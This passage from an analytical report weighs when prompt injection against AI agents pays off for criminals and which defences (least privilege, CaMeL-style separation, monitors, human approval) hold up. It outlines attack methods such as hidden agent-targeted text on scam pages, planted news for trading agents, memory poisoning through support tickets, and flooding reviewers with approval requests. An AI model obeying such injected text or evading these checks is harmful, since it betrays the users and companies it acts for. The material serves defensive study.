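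Agents have also become better at completing tasks with many steps. To take invented figures, if a theft requires ten steps, raising an agent's success rate on each step from 80% to 98% raises its chance of completing the theft from 11% (0.8¹⁰) to 82% (0.98¹⁰). This improvement helps an attacker only if the agent can still be misled, and some newer models resist the older injections much better than their predecessors did.

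Wide deployment lets an attacker profit from attacks that earn little from each agent. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) examines false news stories planted where AI trading agents will read them. A story costs less than a cent to generate, and the paper estimates that an attacker who trades just ahead of the misled agents could make about $10 per agent. With 10,000 agents reading the same feed, the attacker would make $100,000 if all of them believed the story and the profit rose in proportion.

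Attacks have also become cheaper to prepare. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes an automated system for testing agents against prompt injection. Preparing it cost about $20 in fees on top of a subscription to a coding agent, or about $135 without the subscription. These figures cover a research test, and a criminal would also have to deliver the attack, avoid detection and collect the money.

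The main saving for attackers may be expert time. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. The winning team made only 320 queries to the detectors, but its two members took the full 42 days, partly because they were waiting to see what others did. One person working alone finished in 12 days with 608 queries. Researchers often measure effort by counting queries, which makes the slower attack seem to take less effort. The head of AI at Sophos said in 2022 that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature, not optimising an adversarial example. Coding agents have made such engineering much cheaper.

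Automation has made phishing cheaper too. If it halves the cost of every method, criminals have no new reason to switch to attacking agents. Google's argument holds only if agents become more attractive targets relative to people and passwords.

### A break-even condition

An attack on agents is worth an attacker's while if

n × s × v − C > A

Here n is the number of times agents read the hostile content, s is the share of those readings that lead to a successful attack, and v is the value of one success. C is the cost of the attack, and A is the profit the attacker could make by putting the same time and money into the next best method. If the attacker has no other method, A is zero and the attack only has to cover its costs.

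The dollar amounts and numbers of readings in this table are invented. Each success is worth $50, the attack costs $2,000, and a phishing campaign would earn a $20,000 profit for the same effort.

| | Success rate 8% | Success rate 0.2% | Success rate 0.2%, 40 times the reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings by agents | 10,000 | 10,000 | 400,000 |
| Successes | 800 | 20 | 800 |
| Revenue | $40,000 | $1,000 | $40,000 |
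| Profit | $38,000 | −$1,000 | $38,000 |
| Compared with phishing | Better | Worse | Better |

The two success rates are the extremes from the summarising test by Khodayari and colleagues, so for theft they indicate only a plausible range.

An attacker whose success rate falls from 8% to 0.2% needs 40 times the reach or 40 times the value per success to earn the same revenue. More reach may be easy, because a web page costs about the same whether agents read it 10,000 times or 400,000 times. The table assumes the extra readings are free. Raising the value of each success from $50 to $2,000 is harder, because the attacker would have to pick richer victims and learn something about each, which raises C.

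Defenders can use the same reasoning to work out how good a defence has to be. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) derives a condition under which attacks stop paying. If an attempt costs c and a success brings in b, the defender must block a share of attempts greater than

1 − c/b

If each attempt cost an attacker $1 and each success earned $1,000 (both invented figures), a defence would have to block more than 99.9% of attempts to make the attack unprofitable. The threshold is lower when the attacker has a profitable alternative. If the same effort would earn a profit of $99 elsewhere, the threshold becomes 1 − (1 + 99)/1,000, or 90%. An imperfect defence can therefore be enough to send attackers elsewhere while other crimes pay well. If companies became much better at stopping phishing, their agents would need stronger defences to remain as unattractive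 to attackers as before.

However, attackers don't always have to choose between targeting people and targeting agents. The fake documentation site that Zscaler found contained requests for money aimed at both human developers and agents. Adding hidden text for agents to a scam page that is already being built takes almost no extra work or money, so A hardly matters. The main drawback is the risk that the hidden text helps a filter recognise the scam. Attacks on agents could therefore become common as an addition to ordinary fraud long before they would be worth carrying out alone.

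### SQL injection

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands where a website expects ordinary data, such as a name, and the site runs them. The security company Rapid7 (2015) describes the flaw as a failure to separate instructions from data, a description that fits prompt injection equally well.

SQL injection first appeared in print on 25 December 1998, in the hacker magazine *Phrack*. Mass use came about nine years later. In April 2008, Virus Bulletin's *Mass attack infects over half a million web pages* (2008) reported that attackers had used the method to plant malicious code on sites including those of the United Nations and the UK government. eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (2009) quotes Tom Cross, a research manager at IBM, as saying that criminals had worked out how to use SQL injection broadly only in the past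 year or year and a half.

Automation ended the delay. Cert-IST's *The SQL injection attacks of recent months* attributes the scale of the 2008 attacks to a tool that automatically found vulnerable sites through Google and attacked them. According to eWeek's *SQL Attacks*, such programs spared attackers much of the research they had once done on each target. Microsoft's *The latest SQL Injection Attacks* says that "close to nothing" about the wave was new except the automation. The victims had also had years to prepare. Microsoft (2008) warned in a security advisory that the attacks exploited websites whose developers had not followed known practices, rather than a specific flaw in its software.

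In May 2008, the security researcher Joe Stewart (2008) saw the operators of Asprox, a network of hijacked computers that had apparently only sent phishing emails until then, install a SQL injection tool on those computers. Phishing still worked for them, but they added the new method once somebody had built the tool. This is evidence against the idea that criminals will ignore AI agents as long as phishing is profitable.

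Attacks on agents differ from SQL injection in several ways, some of which favor attackers. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but language models have no equally reliable safeguard. Other differences make agents harder to attack. A vulnerable website usually responds the same way every time, so an attacker can perfect a method on one site and expect it to work on the next, but agents are less predictable. Attackers could use a search engine to find vulnerable websites in 2008, but no search engine lists the companies whose agents pay invoices. The nine-year delay before is also a poor forecast for agents, because people had to write the earlier attack tools by hand.

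### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are the precedent for attackers not adopting a method that researchers have studied heavily. By 2022 researchers had worked on attacks against machine learning for nearly 20 years and published thousands of papers, yet Apruzzese and colleagues found hardly any reported incidents. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposed real-world cases, most of them from MITRE's ATLAS. One recurring problem was that academics had carried out the attack without malice, so it was unclear who would want to do it for real. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still reported no concrete evidence that a real attacker had used gradients to evade a network intrusion detection system, but it relied on earlier work by Apruzzese rather than a new search.

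Part of the explanation may be that researchers paid little attention to which attacks would be profitable. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 27% did not mention economics, only 20% included experiments on real systems, and three gave a cost in dollars. Much of the research on agents has the same weakness, since a success rate in a simulated office does not show how much a thief would earn. But agent researchers routinely test commercial models, so their results are closer to what a criminal would encounter.

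The more important difference is that a hijacked agent may be able to send a file or make a payment itself, whereas fooling an image classifier usually only gets the attacker past a defense. A phisher whose page evades the detector, for example, still has to trick a person into typing a password. Attackers also don't need any mathematics to write an injection.

Adversarial examples are therefore the better precedent for attacks that need inside knowledge of a model or heavy computation, such as AgentPoison, whose attacker can inspect the system. SQL injection is the better precedent for attacks that use text anyone can write, copy and automate. These attacks include at least one agent-specific method, the "Summarize with AI" buttons that companies already use to plant text in assistants' memory.

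### Signs that would favour one case or the other

The online game Tensor Trust gives some idea of how an attack method might spread. Players protected an imaginary bank account with instructions to a language model and tried to break into each other's accounts. They could read every attack against their own account and see whether it had worked. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. Within a week, players reused 10% of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating at the time but had not been used against them. Attacks that had nearly worked were reused about as rarely as those that had failed completely. Most of the reuse came from players who were already attacking others.

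The game rewarded attacks and punished nobody, and real criminals rarely get such clear feedback. Still, Chen and colleagues' results suggest that one visibly profitable theft could do more to spread a method than years of published demonstrations, and that existing criminals would be the first to copy it.

The table lists observations that would help to decide between the two cases.

| Observation | Case it favours | How it could mislead |
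|---|---|---|
| The same method appears in thefts from unrelated victims | Growth | Repeated text alone proves little, since site owners placed most of the recurring injections on the web |
| Sellers of ready-made injection tools keep customers and release updates | Growth | An advertisement shows only that the seller hopes for customers |
| Attackers use an agent although an ordinary route was open | Growth | They may be experimenting |
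| Intruders who reach a company's agents leave them alone | Limited adoption | The company may not have logged what its agents read and did |
| Decoy agents read email and web pages for months and meet few serious attacks | Limited adoption | Attackers may be targeting products or industries that the decoys do not resemble |
| Phishing becomes less profitable and attackers still do not turn to agents | Limited adoption | Criminals took about nine years to use SQL injection on a large scale |

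An attacker's choice to use an agent when an ordinary method is available is the most informative of these, because we can infer a preference from it that we can't infer from a success rate. This has happened at least once, when the Nx malware asked its victims' coding agents to search the victims' disks, which it could have searched itself. The agents mostly failed. If later malware of the same kind drops this step, its developers have probably concluded that using agents isn't worth the trouble. If they keep the step and improve it, they have probably found it worthwhile.

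## Designing security that can change as evidence arrives

Anyone who deploys an agent today has to choose its defences before knowing which attacks criminals will adopt. Some defences, such as limiting the agent's permissions, don't require that knowledge. An engineer only needs to know what the agent's job requires, which the company can work out for itself. Filtering hostile text is harder because the engineer needs to know what such text looks like, and evidence about that is thin. The table orders defences by how much knowledge of the attack they need, starting with those that need none.

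| Defence | What its designer must know | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | What the task requires | The harm lies within the permissions the task needs |
| Isolation | Which systems the agent must reach | A necessary connection becomes a way out |
| Short-lived credentials | How long the job takes | The attacker acts before they expire |
| Reversible actions | Which effects someone can undo | Nobody notices in time |
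| Human approval | Which actions matter most | The reviewer approves out of habit |
| Separating instructions from data | Which sources to trust | The task requires acting on untrusted data |
| Trained detectors | Examples that resemble the attack | The attack takes an unfamiliar form |
| Filters and signatures | The attack's wording or code | The attacker rewords it |

### Limits that work whatever the attack

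The invoice agent needs to read one mailbox, look up orders and pay suppliers already on file. If its permissions cover only that, no hidden text can make it delete a database. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking an agent's authorisation at every request, not just at start-up. They also recommend replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire when the job is complete, which cuts the time a thief can use a stolen one from months to minutes.

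Isolation limits what a hijacked agent can reach. A sandboxed agent might be able to read only two folders and contact only three approved web addresses. But an agent that has to send email can also leak data by email, so isolation is weakest when the agent's job requires outside connections. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure it for each new capability.

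Reversible actions give a company time to notice a mistake. Hayum and colleagues contrast draft emails and pending code changes, which people can roll back, with fund transfers and deleted data. Designers can make some transfers and deletions reversible, for instance by holding each payment for a day or keeping deleted files in a recoverable store. Nothing similar works for secrets, because nobody can undo a leak once an attacker has read the file.

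The agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. Their idea of resilience includes agents that stop and ask a person when uncertain, and systems that keep working in part when one function fails. They also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks and should consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent.

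### Whether detectors recognise unfamiliar attacks

A signature is a fixed pattern, such as a phrase or a fragment of code, that software searches for. It catches copies of a known attack with little computation but misses most rewordings. A trained detector is a model that learns from examples to score how suspicious something looks, so it should also recognise some attacks that differ from its examples.

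*Structural Representations for Cross-Attack Generalization in AI Agent Threat Detection* (Iyer, January 2026) tested how far this ability extends, using 2,500 simulated agent runs, half of them attacks. Iyer left one family of attacks out of a detector's training and measured how well the detector recognised that family. A "language" detector used largely telltale content, such as phrases typical of injection. A "sequence" detector used only the order of events, such as a user message followed by a tool call and its result, and a combined detector used both.

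The scores below are AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless run, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Attack family left out of training | Sequence | Language | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all families in training) | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Uncategorised attacks | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| Tool hijacking | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
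| Data theft | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Prompt injection | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Social engineering | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The language detector did well on the attack families it was trained on but worse than guessing on three others. A company that tested it only on known attacks would have missed this weakness.

The sequence detector's scores are encouraging but probably overstate how well it would catch real attacks. It used nine symbols, which record that an agent called a tool but not which tool or with what details. A payment to the printing firm and a payment to a fraudster would be recorded identically. The high scores therefore suggest that the simulated attacks followed a different sequence of steps from the simulated ordinary work, and a real attacker could avoid following a different sequence. Iyer acknowledges that attackers might imitate harmless runs and that the method needs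 testing on real ones.

Detectors already on the market also do best on text that resembles their training data. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared 15 of them, each set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless texts. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in the tool outputs of AgentDojo. Its training data included more than a thousand BIPIA texts. A detector from Horizon-Labs, trained on the kind of text agents read, caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in a second agent benchmark, but only 37.7% in BIPIA. A buyer should therefore test a detector on the outputs of the company's own tools. These detection rates are upper bounds, because nobody adapted the attacks to the detectors.

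False alarms can make a detector unusable. At its normal setting, the detector PIGuard flagged the harmless message "Password updated." and would have interrupted 60% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports one detector that caught 8% of indirect injections and another that flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard with a recent model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. PIGuard stopped all the standard attacks but reduced the share of tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, and attacks that adapted to it still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

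Detectors remain useful against attackers who copy each other, and their alerts can supply some of the evidence that defenders lack, but they are a poor choice as the only barrier between an attacker and a payment.

### Treating the model as an untrusted component

Training cannot guarantee that a model will ignore injected instructions, but the software that carries out its tool calls is ordinary code and can apply the same rule every time. Many security researchers conclude that designers should put security rules in that software and assume that an attacker may control everything the model produces.

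Operating systems already treat their users this way. The kernel, the core program that controls a computer's files and hardware, enforces its rules even if a user has fallen for a trick. Pirch and colleagues compare the language model to the user and the agent's software to the kernel. Tools correspond to system calls, the fixed requests that programs can make to the kernel, and skills correspond to programs.

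Several operating-system protections carry over to agents. A phone app has to declare which data it wants, and a weather skill should similarly have no access to private email. A kernel prevents programs from reading or altering each other's memory. An agent could likewise give each tool call a fresh context with only the data it needs, but none of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested does this. Operating systems can also make a log append-only, while most agents keep simple log files that a malicious skill can overwrite.

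A processor can mark part of its memory as data and refuse to run anything stored there as code, but language models have no dependable equivalent. Pirch and colleagues therefore recommend labelling untrusted data with its origin and checking the resulting tool calls outside the model.

Such a check stops more attacks when it is more precise. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) presents four monitors that inspect each tool call and tests them against 33 attack variants. A simple list of allowed tools let through 27, because attackers can misuse an allowed tool. Basic checks on the details of each call, such as the recipient's address, let through 18, and more careful checks let through six. The strictest monitor, which permitted only what the user's own request called for, let through one.

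The researchers then ran the strictest monitor with two small open models. The models attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacks, and the monitor let it through in 1.3% and 7.7%. For the larger model, a detector combined with marking of untrusted text stopped every attack. But these attacks were fixed in advance, and Aljumaily and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive attackers beat 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The monitor's advantage is that it checks the action, which doesn't change when an attack is reworded.

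### What it costs to keep instructions and data apart

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, the best-known design that enforces this separation, divides the work between a planning model and a reading model. CaMeL would handle the invoice task as follows.

1. The planning model sees only the manager's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the total, compares it with the order and, if they match, pays the supplier and sends a reply.
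2. The software runs the program. When a step requires reading the invoice, the reading model does it. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as the total.
3. The software keeps track of where each value came from. Before each tool call it checks the company's policies, one of which might forbid paying an account number that came from an email.

Hidden text in the invoice could make the reading model return a false total, but it could not add a step to the program.

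*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks failed against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but they were standard attacks that had not been adapted to that model.

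All the attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. An agent would copy untrusted text into its instructions for the next agent, whose planning model then treated that text as the user's request, so protecting each agent separately was not enough. An extended version of CaMeL passes instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, and no attack succeeded against it.

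With the protection, the agents could complete fewer tasks. On another benchmark, CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write its program before it sees any of the data.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without the policies in step 3, and adding them can reduce task completion much further. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With policies on, it blocked every attack but completed 37.5% of the tasks, compared with about 70% with policies off. *SPA* (2026), which describes a similar design, reports that tracking untrusted data reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%. Only four of 949 attacks had succeeded without the tracking, and the tracking stopped those four.

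These figures support critics' claim that broad limits remove much of what makes an agent useful, but newer designs suggest that the loss can be smaller. Garby and colleagues built RANDORI, an agent whose planning model can specify that a particular piece of untrusted data may feed a sensitive action, before it reads anything an attacker could have written. RANDORI completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and the attack succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. The completion rates are uncertain because the test has only 16 different tasks. *ATrust* (2026) reports that attack success fell from 50% to under 4%, with a loss of less than two percentage points on ordinary tasks, although it used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model.

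Both successful attacks on RANDORI involved the same task. The user told the agent to pay whatever a file requested, and the attacker had changed the file. When the researchers took away the agent's ability to approve untrusted data, the attack failed, but so did the legitimate task.

Strict separation suits some jobs better than others. An invoice agent does the same few things every month, so a fixed plan barely limits it. A research assistant has to choose its next step based on what it has just read, so a fixed plan would defeat much of its purpose. A company could let the research assistant read more freely but not let it pay anyone.

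### Approvals that become routine

Human approval works against any attack, provided that the human notices something wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests.

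Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace most requests with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than a real developer would. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is strong evidence of fatigue. The classifier isn't subject to fatigue, but like any detector it can miss attacks. It missed 12% of the attacks that outside researchers designed to defeat it, and 7% after improvements. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

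Other evidence points to poorly designed approval requests as well as fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents that work with files. In 80, the user had switched off approvals, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the action would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or deadlines rather than trust, so software that learns from past approvals could widen an agent's permissions for the wrong reason.

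An attacker who controls an agent can also wear a reviewer down by asking again. If a reviewer misses one bad request in ten, the chance of approving at least one out of 25 is

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%

Aljumaily and colleagues found nearly the same figure in a simulation where human approval was the only defence. When they added fatigue to the simulation, the attacks always succeeded. They propose an approval budget, where the software refuses all further requests after a set number. A budget of three would reduce the chance in this example to 27%.

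It is better to ask people for approval less often and to ask questions they can answer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut requests by 84%. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) limits each approval to the exact effect the reviewer saw. Its agents completed all 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks with an average of 0.75 requests per task, but the approvers were simulated, and flooding them with requests still worked about half the time. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests could also show whether an action is recoverable. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents but only 3% of individual requests, which may mean that people think harder about a whole plan than about one command.

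Companies that buy a finished product may not have these options. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often let users choose only between constant permission requests and an automatic reviewer that they have little control over.

### Harm from permitted actions

Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Hidden text in one invoice leads the agent to copy the full records into a file, and the agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so only someone who knows what went into the file can see the violation.

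Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, used this example to study what reviewers need to see. Eighty volunteers judged 12 requests each, half of them harmful. With an ordinary approval request, they approved 55% of the harmful ones. This fell to 32.5% when the user's original instruction and a full log of events were added, and to 24.2% with a short statement of the combined consequence, linked to the relevant events. Most of the benefit came from the extra information. The further gain from summarising it could be due to chance, and reviewers took about twice as long as with the ordinary request.

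Software can make the same connection if it records which files and messages each new file came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this. When allowed to block actions, it cut the share of cases in which one agent had harmful effects from 43.3% to 5%. CaMeL's own policies would be harder to use for this because they check one tool call at a time, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out. They can use information about where the data came from but cannot state a rule about the order of several calls.

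An attacker can also falsify the facts behind an agent's actions without changing the actions themselves. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. They succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 25% of the time against CaMeL without policies, and 23.1% with policies. CaMeL failed partly because a fault in its software made it lose track of where some values came from. *Bounded Agents* (2026) identifies a more basic limit. In 78% of the cases its controls failed to stop, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, such as a payment during a payment task.

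No permission rule can fully solve this, because the permission is necessary. Checking the facts with a source the attacker does not control helps, for example by telephoning a supplier whose bank details have changed. A limit on amounts helps when that check fails.

### What makes a design revisable

A design is revisable if its owner can change one defence without rebuilding the agent and can then tell whether the change worked. This depends partly on where the rules are, because if they are scattered through prompts and the code of individual tools, nobody can be sure a change has reached all of them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a central point that decides on each request as it comes in. A company can then replace a rule in one place and restore the old version if the new one causes trouble.

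If the company's logs contain every tool call and the origin of the data in it, engineers can test a new rule on last year's calls without running the model again, because the rule is ordinary code. They will see which attacks the rule would have stopped and which legitimate jobs it would have interrupted. The result is an estimate, since an agent may try another route when a call is refused. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests and watched the agent continue with a different approach.

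The agencies also recommend widening an agent's autonomy in stages and narrowing it again after failures. The invoice agent might begin by drafting payments, then pay known suppliers up to a limit, and later handle larger sums. A clean record at one stage is limited evidence of safety. If an agent has done no harm in n independent runs, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, which is 1% after 300 runs. This calculation also assumes that future runs will resemble past ones, which may not hold if attackers have not yet tried. The company should therefore choose each stage based on how much it could afford to lose, as well as how well the previous stage went.

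Some events should trigger a review between scheduled ones, such as a new model, a changed tool description, a series of blocked actions or a published attack on a similar agent. Vendors changed more than a third of the ChatGPT and Claude connectors during the six-week study described earlier, so an annual review would miss most changes. Some responses can be automatic. The agencies suggest protocols that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly.

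The agencies recommend deciding which rules an agent needs by using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, and its security extension, STPA-Sec. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls each action, and ask when each action would be unsafe. For the invoice agent, a payment is unsafe if nobody has verified the account, if it happens twice or if it happens before the comparison with the order is complete. Failing to pay can also be unsafe. Each answer suggests a rule. The method suits a field with little threat intelligence because analysts don't need to know how an attacker would cause the problem. It can also reveal failures that arise from interactions between components that each work correctly. Analysts must still identify the relevant losses and map the system accurately. The agencies recommend a companion method,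 CAST, for investigating incidents.

### The support-ticket agent

In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent sorts customers' support tickets and looks up their accounts. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. The agent relies on authorisation decisions it saved earlier, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions that should require a fresh check. Because the agent is poorly isolated from the other agents, the attacker then moves on to those that handle billing and refunds.

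The attacker in this scenario doesn't need to deceive a model, and conventional controls would interrupt the attack at several points. Suppose the company adopts them. The scheduling component can read only calendars. Every account lookup needs fresh authorisation for the customer who opened the ticket. A separate agent issues refunds, with its own short-lived credentials and a limit of $2,000 a day, and the company holds each refund for three days before paying it.

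Now suppose a new report describes a method in which attackers write tickets that cause support agents to save a false refund policy in memory. Weeks later, the agents refund the attackers for goods they never returned. The report and the dollar figures are invented, but the method is a form of memory poisoning.

| Control | Does it hold? | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh authorisation for each lookup | Yes, a ticket still opens only its own customer's account | Nothing |
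| Restricted scheduling component | It plays no part in this attack | Nothing |
| Separate refund agent | Only partly, because it believes the ticket agent's statement that a refund is due | It should check the company's record of returned goods |
| Daily limit and three-day wait | Yes, they cap the loss | Perhaps a lower limit during the investigation |
| Filter for hostile text | Probably not, because the wording is new | Add the reported examples and measure false alarms |
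| Agent's memory | No, any ticket can lead to a lasting note | Notes that come from tickets should not affect other cases |

If the company discovers the fraud after ten days, the attackers will have claimed at most $20,000. The company can cancel the last three days' refunds, which reduces the maximum loss to $14,000. These limits work even though nobody designed them for this attack. The most important change, checking the record of returns, doesn't depend on the attack's wording, so it will stop variants that the report doesn't mention.

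The logs can show whether the company is already a victim. Investigators would first list every memory note that came from a ticket, then find the later runs that read those notes, and look in those runs for refunds without a matching return. This search doesn't rely on known phrases either. They could also apply the new rule to all past refunds. If it would have blocked 60, staff can find out how many were fraudulent and how many went to honest customers whose returns the warehouse forgot to record.

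If the logs contain only the refunds, investigators can still find refunds issued without a return, but they can't tell whether a planted note or the agent's own mistake caused them. In that case the company should start recording memory changes and move the refund agent back to an earlier stage of autonomy, with staff approving each refund, until there are enough new records to judge.
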